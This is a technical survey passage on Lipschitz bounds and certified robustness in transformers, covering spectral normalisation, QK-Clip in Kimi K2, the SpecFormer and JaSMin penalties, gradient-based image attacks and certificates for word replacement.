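| Spectral normalisation | 16 | $10^{264}$ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% | 160 |

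The constrained model that matched the baseline was trained on four times as much text, so the match understates how much the constraint reduces accuracy. With equal amounts of text, the best constrained model scored about three points below the baseline. But the constraints did replace the usual methods of keeping training stable, since the same architecture diverged when the constraints were removed.

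A bound of $10^{264}$ is too large to be useful in practice. It guarantees that the output moves by at most 1 only if the input perturbation is at most $10^{-264}$, but neighbouring double-precision numbers near 1 are about $2\times10^{-16}$ apart.

### Where a bound of $10^{264}$ comes from

Most of the number comes from worst-case token sizes. Without normalisation layers, Newhouse and colleagues have to bound the size of the tokens at every depth from the weight norms. Suppose every weight matrix has norm exactly 16. An attention step can then lengthen the longest token by a factor of at most

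$$\frac{23}{24}+\frac1{24}\cdot\frac{16\times16}{3}\approx4.5,$$

and a feed-forward step by a factor of at most 10.4. Starting from tokens of size 1, the limit after twelve layers is about $10^{20}$.

The constant of each attention block grows with the square of the token size $r$. For weight norms of 16, it is at most

$$\frac{16}{3}\,\big(16+2\times16^3\,r^2\big).$$

Multiplying the constants of all 24 residual steps gives about $10^{273}$, roughly $10^9$ times the published $10^{264}$. The growth of the token-size limit accounts for 221 of the 273 powers of ten, so the same calculation would give $10^{52}$ if token size were limited to 1 throughout.

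The bound is also sensitive to the weight norms. Spectral normalisation left norms about 10% above their target because it used only two rounds of the power method. Raising every norm in this calculation by 10%, from 16 to 17.6, multiplies the bound by about $10^{22}$, so a valid certificate must use the actual norms rather than the intended limit.

Real tokens were far smaller than the worst case. The largest activation entry in a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160. A token's root-mean-square size cannot exceed its largest entry, so using 160 as the token size at every layer gives a local bound of about $10^{105}$ for the inputs in that batch. Token size therefore explains much, but not all, of the gap between the worst-case bound and ordinary behaviour. The local bound still assumes that every block amplifies the most damaging perturbation from the block before.

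The network's true Lipschitz constant remains unknown. Activation sizes do not measure sensitivity, and Newhouse and colleagues do not report the norm of the whole network's Jacobian at any input. Estimating that norm with the power method could give a lower bound on the constant.

For the same reason, the drop to 21.2% measures the effect of forcing the composed bound below 10, which is a much stronger restriction than keeping the true Lipschitz constant small. Other networks may have a true constant below 10 even though their composed bound is far larger. Newhouse and colleagues suggest that tighter methods of calculation could lower the bounds, but leave this to future work.

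A bound that is too high to certify anything may still help to compare layers, because an overestimate common to all layers does not change their order. *Spectral-Guided Diffusion* (Shihab, Al Ahsan and Sharma, 2026) uses the same product of attention and feed-forward factors to motivate a score based on each layer's weights. Diffusion models run a network many times to produce one output, and layers with low scores reuse an earlier result in the later runs. With 35% of the layer evaluations, ranking layers by this score preserved the quality of an 8-billion-parameter language model better than choosing them at random or by depth. The paper states that the score is not a certificate, since weights alone do not determine how later layers amplify an error.

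### Learning the norm instead of capping it

Some training methods control query and key weights for the sake of stability and do not aim for a bound on the whole network. Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse*, replace every weight matrix $W$ with

$$\widehat W=\frac{\gamma}{\|W\|_2}\,W,$$

where $\gamma$ is a learned number that starts at 1. This operation, called spectral reparameterisation, divides all singular values by the largest and then multiplies them by $\gamma$. The spectral norm of $\widehat W$ is therefore exactly $|\gamma|$. Training can raise $\gamma$ without limit, so the method gives no Lipschitz bound in advance, although anyone can read the norms off the trained model.

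The reparameterisation is meant to make the norm change smoothly. Zhai and colleagues argue that the spectral norm of a typical Adam update to a $w\times w$ matrix grows at least like $\sqrt w$, so wide matrices can gain norm quickly. The reparameterisation makes the norm depend on a single number whose updates do not grow with the width.

They were trying to prevent entropy collapse, in which attention rows become almost one-hot during training. The entropy of a row, $-\sum_jp_j\log p_j$, is 0 for a one-hot row and $\log n$ for a uniform one. Zhai and colleagues prove a lower limit on it. With $s=\|A\|_2\|X\|_2^2$ and $\beta=e^{-s\sqrt{n/(n-1)}}$, every row has entropy at least

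$$\log\big(1+(n-1)\beta\big)+\frac{s\sqrt{n(n-1)}\,\beta}{1+(n-1)\beta}.$$

For 100 tokens, the lower bound on entropy is 4.595 at $s=1$, close to the maximum of 4.605, but only 0.047 at $s=10$. Some inputs and weights reach this bound, so entropy can collapse when the score matrix is large, although it does not have to.

To test whether entropy collapse causes instability, Zhai and colleagues multiplied all attention scores by ten partway through training a vision transformer. Doing this at epoch 10, while the learning rate was still rising, drove entropy almost to zero and made training unstable. When they did it at epoch 50 instead, the model recovered but ended with lower accuracy. High sensitivity may have contributed to the instability, but the experiment does not establish this, because larger scores raise sensitivity mainly when they are nearly tied.

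The learned $\gamma$ greatly improved accuracy. In 250-epoch ImageNet runs without normalisation before each block, the vision transformer ViT-B reached 81.9% with spectral reparameterisation but only 69.8% with plain spectral normalisation, which fixes every norm at 1. Reparameterisation also made training more stable across learning rates, batch sizes and warm-up settings. All eight combinations tested converged with the reparameterised weights, whereas seven diverged with the standard recipe.

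### Clipping the query and key weights

A more selective method appeared in Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025), a report on a language model with one trillion parameters from the company Moonshot AI. Its optimiser, MuonClip, combines Muon with a rule called QK-Clip. During each training step, the rule records the largest score $S$ that a head produces on the current batch. If $S$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$, the rule rescales that head's query and key matrices after the optimiser's update:

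$$W_Q\leftarrow\sqrt{\tau/S}\;W_Q,\qquad W_K\leftarrow\sqrt{\tau/S}\;W_K.$$

The threshold for Kimi K2 was 100. If a head produces a score of 400, both matrices shrink by half, so the score matrix $A$ and all its singular values shrink to a quarter of their size. This would bring the score back to 100 if nothing else had changed. Heads whose scores are all below the threshold stay as they are.

Kimi K2 needs a modified rule because its attention heads share the part of their keys that encodes position. Shrinking the shared part would affect every head, so the rule leaves it unchanged and multiplies the matching part of the query by the full factor $\tau/S$. Kimi K2's compressed form of attention also rules out query-key normalisation, because the model does not construct the full keys when it generates text.

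The rule addresses a common problem in large-scale training, attention scores that keep growing. In a test model with 53 billion parameters trained with Muon, the largest scores quickly exceeded 1,000. The Kimi Team saw such growth less often with AdamW. They hypothesize that because Muon strengthens many directions of a weight matrix equally, its updates are more likely to reinforce a direction that is already strong. Attention scores are products of queries and keys, so growth in either the query or the key matrix compounds.

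This is compatible with Muon's hard limit on weight norms because that limit can be very loose. Kimi K2's version of Muon multiplies updates by $0.2\sqrt m$, where $m$ is the longer side of the matrix. With $m=7{,}168$, the model's width, and a weight decay of 0.1, the limit on the spectral norm is about 169. The product of a query norm and a key norm could then reach about 29,000, which is large enough to allow enormous scores.

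Kimi K2 trained with QK-Clip on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike. QK-Clip acted on 12.7% of heads at some point in the first 70,000 steps and on none afterwards. In a 3-billion-parameter model, even a threshold of 30 had a negligible effect on the loss. The full model's run was not compared with an unclipped run at the same scale, so it does not show how much QK-Clip improved stability.

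QK-Clip controls the scores that occur in training, which is weaker than controlling $\|A\|_2$. Other tokens of the same length could align better with the strongest directions of $A$ and produce much higher scores. The rule also depends only on the largest positive score, so a row with scores of 0 and $-1{,}000$ does not trigger it. Even limiting every possible score to 100 in absolute value would leave a very large composed bound. With a value matrix of norm 1, one head would have a largest-token bound of 201, and the residual connection would raise the layer's factor to 202. Over the 61 layers of Kimi K2, these factors multiply to about $4\times10^{140}$.

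## Do smaller Lipschitz constants make a model harder to attack?

A smaller Lipschitz constant makes a classifier provably harder to attack only if the classifier still separates its classes by as wide a margin. In vision transformers, penalising attention's sensitivity has raised accuracy under weak attacks, sometimes by a lot. But without adversarial training, a strong attack still makes the penalised models misclassify most images.

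### From a constant to a certificate

A classifier computes one number per class, called a logit, and chooses the class with the largest. Let $c$ be the class it chooses for an input $x$. The margin is the lead of that class over its closest rival:

$$m=f_c(x)-\max_{j\ne c}f_j(x).$$

Suppose the vector of logits has Lipschitz constant $L$ in the Euclidean norm. A perturbation $\delta$ then moves the logits by at most $L\|\delta\|$ in total. The difference $f_c-f_j$ is the inner product of the logits with a vector that has one entry of 1, one of $-1$ and zeros elsewhere. That vector has length $\sqrt2$, so by Cauchy–Schwarz

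$$f_c(x+\delta)-f_j(x+\delta)\ \ge\ m-\sqrt2\,L\,\|\delta\|.$$

The right-hand side stays positive as long as

$$\|\delta\|<\frac{m}{\sqrt2\,L},$$

and no perturbation below this size changes the decision. The factor $\sqrt2$ covers the case in which the leading logit falls while a rival rises by the same amount. A classifier with the two logits $Lx/\sqrt2$ and $-Lx/\sqrt2$ behaves this way everywhere, so the factor cannot be smaller in general. Luo and colleagues prove a version for every $\ell_p$ norm, with $2^{1-1/p}$ in place of $\sqrt2$. If one measures perturbations and logits by their largest entry, the factor is 2.

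With a margin of 2 and $L=10$, the certified radius is 0.141. A CIFAR image has 32 by 32 pixels and 3,072 colour values. If each value is scaled from 0 to 1, this radius covers a change of 36 brightness levels out of 255 in a single value, or about two thirds of a level in all of them at once.

At a margin of 2, $L=10^{27}$ gives a certified radius of $1.4\times10^{-27}$. The composed bound for the twelve attention layers, each with a bound of 193, was of this order in the largest-token norm. That bound also applies here if the classifier reads its logits from one token, or from the average of all tokens, through a matrix of norm 1. The smallest possible change to an 8-bit image is one level in one colour value, a distance of 0.0039. At the same margin, a certificate covers that change only if $L$ is below 361.

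The certified radius depends on the ratio of the margin $m$ to the Lipschitz constant $L$, not on $L$ alone. Dividing all logits by 1,000 divides both $m$ and $L$ by 1,000, so every decision and certified radius stays the same. Training for a larger certified radius therefore has to address both quantities. Luo and colleagues describe a method from 2018 that adds $\sqrt2\,rL$ to every wrong logit during training, where $r$ is the radius to certify. The loss becomes small only when the correct class leads by more than this amount, which is about 2 for $r=0.141$ and $L=10$.

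### Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly with a certified radius at least as large as a chosen budget. It is a lower limit on the share that the model classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget, and a loose bound on $L$ makes it too low. Accuracy under attack is an upper limit on the same share, and a weak attack makes it too high because it misses perturbations that would cause errors.

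The usual attacks follow the gradient of the model's loss. If each entry of the input may change by at most $\epsilon$, the first-order increase in the loss is largest when every entry moves by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction of its own gradient's sign. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes this one step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps of size $\alpha$, and after each one returns the perturbation to the permitted set:

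$$\delta\leftarrow\Pi_\epsilon\big(\delta+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta\,\mathrm{loss})\big).$$

AutoAttack runs several attacks on each image and counts the image as broken if any of them succeeds. Adversarial training perturbs images with an attack and trains the model to classify them correctly.

These attacks limit the largest change to any entry, whereas the certificate above uses Euclidean length. On a CIFAR image, changing each colour value by up to 2/255 can produce a change of Euclidean length 0.43. To certify against all such changes with a margin of 2, the model's Lipschitz constant from pixels to logits would have to be below about 3.3.

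### SpecFormer: a penalty on the weight norms

SpecFormer adds the squared spectral norms of the query, key and value matrices to the training loss. Hu and colleagues update their estimate of each norm at every training step with one iteration of the power method. Training took 1.5 times as long as for an ordinary vision transformer, and 2.5 times as long with adversarial training.

They fine-tuned several existing image models trained on ImageNet. The table gives their results for ViT-B, a vision transformer from 2021, with and without the penalty. The PGD attack took two steps with a budget of 2/255 in standard training, and 20 steps with a budget of 8/255 in adversarial training. Imagenette is a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes.

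| Training and data | Clean accuracy | Under PGD | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, CIFAR-10 | 92.97% → 96.51% | 31.88% → 52.91% | 9.12% → 10.39% |
| Standard, CIFAR-100 | 78.24% → 85.73% | 14.14% → 27.48% | 5.91% → 6.58% |
| Standard, Imagenette | 98.40% → 99.80% | 52.60% → 58.40% | 11.60% → 20.00% |
| Adversarial, CIFAR-10 | 82.70% → 87.22% | 52.65% → 52.55% | 48.27% → 48.80% |
| Adversarial, CIFAR-100 | 61.18% → 54.91% | 30.16% → 27.73% | 26.14% → 22.80% |
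| Adversarial, Imagenette | 91.40% → 89.80% | 67.40% → 64.80% | 64.40% → 62.00% |

Under standard training, the penalty raised every figure. But clean accuracy also rose, so there were more correctly classified images that could survive an attack. On CIFAR-100, the share of correctly classified images that survived AutoAttack was 7.6% without the penalty and 7.7% with it. The share that survived two-step PGD rose from 18% to 32%, so the measured gain depends heavily on which attack is used.

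Under adversarial training, ViT-B did worse on CIFAR-100 and Imagenette by every measure in the table. DeiT-S, a smaller model, improved slightly on all three datasets, by 0.2 to 0.6 points under AutoAttack. On full ImageNet, adversarially trained ViT-B gained 1.5 points of clean accuracy and 0.2 points under PGD with 20 steps. Hu and colleagues report gains averaged across models and datasets, which obscure ViT-B's losses on CIFAR-100 and Imagenette.

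Some of the attacks look too weak to settle the question. One comparison model, a Swin transformer with LipsFormer's attention, kept only 0.05% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under single-step FGSM but 35.94% under two-step PGD with the same budget, so the two-step attack evidently missed perturbations that a single step could find. ViT-S, a small vision transformer, kept 31.90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD after adversarial training with the penalty, but 47.07% under AutoAttack, which is normally the stronger attack. Either the budgets differed or the AutoAttack run was weaker than it should have been.

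The same experiments included three designs from earlier sections that have a Lipschitz constant over all inputs: L2 attention, LipschitzNorm and LipsFormer. In most settings all three were less accurate than ordinary dot-product attention, both on clean images and under attack, so a finite constant did not by itself make them robust. For adversarially trained ViT-B on CIFAR-10, accuracy under AutoAttack was 48.27% with dot-product attention, 39.78% with L2 attention, 29.13% with LipschitzNorm and 21.56% with LipsFormer. Hu and colleagues suggest that the constraints limited what these models could express. If the pretrained weights came from dot-product models, the three designs also started at a disadvantage.

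### JaSMin: a penalty on the softmax's sensitivity

Yudin and colleagues penalise the attention weights instead of the weight matrices. Their method, JaSMin, uses their bound on the spectral norm of the softmax Jacobian. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two largest weights in a row, the basic version adds

$$\lambda\sum_{\text{heads}}\ \max_{\text{rows}}\ \log\big(p_1(1-p_1+p_2)\big)$$

to the loss, with the sum running over all heads in all layers. If the expression inside the logarithm is at most 0.1, for example, then $p_1(1-p_1)\le0.1$, so $p_1$ is either below 0.113 or above 0.887. The penalty pushes rows out of the range between, towards spread-out or nearly one-hot weights.

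A second version encourages spread-out rows by penalising the logarithm of $g_1/g_k$, where $g_k=p_k(1-p_k+p_{k+1})$ and $p_k$ is the $k$-th largest weight. This ratio is 1 when at least the $k+1$ largest weights are equal. For a row of ten weights of 0.1, it is 1.11 at $k=10$. If the ratio is at most $\gamma$, the softmax norm is at most $\gamma/k$, because $p_k$ cannot exceed $1/k$. With $k=10$ and a ratio of 2, the norm is at most 0.2. The penalty fails with the mask of a text-generating model because it becomes infinite at the first $k-1$ positions, which have fewer than $k$ tokens to attend to.

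The table shows results for ViT-B on CIFAR-100, averaged over three runs. PGD took four steps and AutoAttack ten.

| Training | Clean | FGSM, 4/255 | PGD, 2/255 | PGD, 4/255 | AutoAttack, 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 91.05% | 39.86% | 27.47% | 13.11% | 2.10% |
| SpecFormer's penalty | 90.06% | 37.65% | 28.08% | 12.61% | 3.05% |
| JaSMin, basic version | 88.83% | 41.38% | 32.58% | 18.90% | 3.62% |
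| JaSMin, ratio with $k=10$ | 91.08% | 42.34% | 30.29% | 15.47% | 2.45% |

The basic version lowered clean accuracy by 2.2 points and raised accuracy under the stronger PGD attack by 5.8 points. Under AutoAttack, accuracy rose by 1.5 points, and the model still misclassified more than 96% of the images. The attacks used so few steps that even these figures are probably too high, since a longer attack could only find more failures. The ratio version did not lower clean accuracy, but it raised accuracy under AutoAttack by only 0.35 points.

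The trade-off was different on Imagenette, where the ratio version with $k=30$ raised accuracy from 15.13% to 20.67% under the stronger PGD attack and from 6.86% to 10.62% under AutoAttack. Clean accuracy fell from 98.00% to 97.07%, and accuracy under FGSM fell slightly.

SpecFormer's penalty helped much less in this comparison than in the original experiments. Different unpenalised models may explain part of the gap. Yudin and colleagues started from a ViT-B with 91.05% clean accuracy on CIFAR-100, whereas Hu and colleagues' baseline reached 78.24%, and this lower accuracy left more room for any useful regularisation to help. The rerun also tried few settings of the penalty's strength. The penalty gained nearly a point under AutoAttack, about two thirds of JaSMin's gain, but nothing under the stronger PGD attack.

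Yudin and colleagues also measured sensitivity directly. They removed the layer that turns image patches into tokens and used the power method to find the Jacobian norm of the remaining network at every test image. JaSMin lowered these norms considerably, while SpecFormer's penalty hardly changed their average. These results link JaSMin's gains to lower sensitivity more directly than attack results could. They don't certify robustness for any image, because each norm describes the network only at the image itself, not at perturbed versions of it.

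Another weakness of the basic version is that its penalty is very low in the worst case for the value path, when every row puts nearly all its weight on the same token. Hu and colleagues describe an attack that creates this case by adding an image patch that draws the attention of all queries to one key that the attacker controls.

Nearly one-hot attention rows can also make an evaluation misleading. They pass almost no gradient back through the scores, and FGSM and PGD use gradients to choose a direction. Accuracy under these attacks can therefore rise because the attacks miss adversarial inputs that still exist nearby. This would be consistent with accuracy improving more under PGD than under AutoAttack, but the published results are not enough to separate this effect from real robustness.

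### The same question without attention

The clearest contrast between a low and a high bound comes from networks without attention. Newhouse and colleagues trained two feed-forward networks to classify CIFAR-10 images. One used the Muon optimiser and the spectral soft cap and had a Lipschitz bound of 15.2, while the other used AdamW with weight decay and had a bound of 7,618.8. Both classified about 45% of clean images correctly. On 2,000 test images, the network with the lower bound kept more of its accuracy as the attack grew stronger. Its average probability for the correct class started lower but fell more slowly.

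Both bounds use root-mean-square sizes. For 3,072 inputs and 10 logits, multiplying the bounds by $\sqrt{10/3072}$ converts them to the certificate's norm. If the pixel values are on a scale from 0 to 1, the converted bounds are 0.87 for the constrained network and 435 for the other. Each unit of margin then certifies a radius of 0.82 for the constrained network and 0.0016 for the other.

These two radii are not directly comparable, because the margins differ. Dividing the second network's logits by 501 would also have brought its bound down to 15.2 without changing its robustness. The slower decline under attack is therefore the relevant evidence, because rescaling could produce it only by interfering with the attack's gradients. The two networks were also trained with different optimisers, so the experiment does not isolate the bound as the cause. The product rule is far tighter for a small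 feed-forward network than for a transformer, so a similar result for attention does not follow.

One response is to build a certifiable vision model without attention. Yudin and colleagues mention LipShiFT, a 2025 design that keeps the general layout of a vision transformer but replaces attention with a shift operation, which moves features between neighbouring positions in a fixed pattern. Because the shift uses no attention scores, its sensitivity does not depend on the size of the tokens. However, the model also can't adjust which positions it combines based on the content of the image.

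### Bounding attention around one input

A certificate only needs to bound the logits on a small region around the image, so it does not need a constant that holds for all inputs. Luo and colleagues review several methods that do this for ReLU networks. Some derive a gradient bound from the activation patterns possible in the region. Integer programming gives exact answers, but only for small networks. CLEVER estimates the local constant from sampled gradients, so it gives no proof.

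Linear relaxation extends the idea to attention. The verifier carries a lower and an upper bound through the network for every intermediate quantity, each a linear function of the input. Linear layers preserve such bounds exactly. The difficult steps are the products of queries with keys, the softmax and the products of attention weights with values. Suppose a query entry $q$ lies between $l_q$ and $u_q$, and a key entry $k$ between $l_k$ and $u_k$. Since $(q-l_q)(k-l_k)\ge0$ and $(q-l_q)(u_k-k)\ge0$,

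$$l_k\,q+l_q\,k-l_ql_k\ \le\ qk\ \le\ u_k\,q+l_q\,k-l_qu_k.$$

Both sides are linear in $q$ and $k$. They differ by at most $(u_q-l_q)(u_k-l_k)$, the product of the two ranges, so halving both ranges makes the maximum difference four times smaller.

A verifier can get a much tighter bound by considering only a small region of inputs, as a three-token example shows. Let the tokens be single numbers, $x_1$, 10 and $-10$, with all weights equal to 1, and let $x_1$ vary between 0.9 and 1.1. The first token's score is at least 9 with the second token, at most 1.21 with itself, and at most $-9$ with the third. The second token therefore gets more than 99.9% of the attention weight, and the first output stays between 9.996 and 10. For $x_1$ between $-10$ and 10, the Lipschitz constant is at least 67. A bound based on that constant would allow the output to move by 6.7 when $x_1$ moves by 0.1, which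 is more than a thousand times the actual change in the smaller region.

The advantage disappears near a tie. If $x_1$ varies between $-0.1$ and $0.1$ instead, the first output ranges from $-5.76$ to $5.76$, and any correct verifier must report a range at least that wide.

The errors also grow as the bounds pass through the network. With $d_k=64$, a score is a sum of 64 products divided by 8. If every query and key entry has a range of 0.1, the linear bounds on the score differ by at most 0.08. If the ranges have grown to 1 by a later layer, the bounds can differ by 8. Because the softmax exponentiates its scores, an uncertainty of 8 can change the ratio of two attention weights by a factor of about 3,000, which leaves the verifier with almost no information about which tokens receive attention. Relaxation therefore works best for shallow networks and small regions. The verifier must also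 repeat its calculation for every input, whereas one Lipschitz constant applies to all inputs.

### Replacing a word

Small perturbations are a natural threat for images. Text has no small perturbations in the same sense, because its words come from a finite list and replacing one means jumping from one token vector to another.

Replacing a token usually moves its vector much farther than a certified radius. Suppose two token vectors have width 768 and length $\sqrt{768}\approx27.7$. If they are perpendicular, they lie 39 apart. Even if they are very similar, with a cosine of 0.9, they lie 12.4 apart. A model with a Lipschitz constant of 10 from token vectors to logits and a margin of 2 has a certified radius of 0.141, which is almost 90 times smaller than 12.4. For the replacement to fall within that radius, the cosine would have to exceed 0.99998.

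Large vocabularies weaken the certificate further. For the language model with an enforced bound of 10, changes in the logits are measured by their root-mean-square size. With about 50,000 logits, a change of root-mean-square size 1 could in principle fall entirely on two of them. At a margin of 2, the certified radius is therefore only 0.0006 in the rescaled norm, while the replacement with cosine 0.9 has size 0.45 in the same norm.

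If an attacker can replace only one token, a tester doesn't need a bound. A text of 100 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000 allow five million single replacements, and the tester can run the model on all of them. Two replacements allow more than $10^{13}$. If the attacker can choose only among 20 synonyms at each of five positions, there are about four million versions, which is again few enough to test. Bounds become valuable when there are too many combinations to test, but the region that contains them all is then wide, and both Lipschitz bounds and relaxations are loose over wide regions.

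Another approach measures the distance between texts directly, using the Levenshtein distance, which is the number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. LipsLev, a 2024 method by Luo and colleagues, trains text classifiers to have a Lipschitz constant of 1 in this distance by dividing each layer's output by that layer's Lipschitz constant. If one edit can change the chosen class's lead by at most 1, a lead of 2.5 guarantees that two edits cannot change the decision. This guarantee does not depend on how far an edit moves the input in token space. The method applies to convolutional classifiers, which combine characters in a fixed pattern, but not to attention.

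Changing one letter can change a sentence's correct label, as when "it is now safe" becomes "it is not safe". A classifier that labels both sentences correctly therefore cannot have a certificate for either at an edit distance of one.
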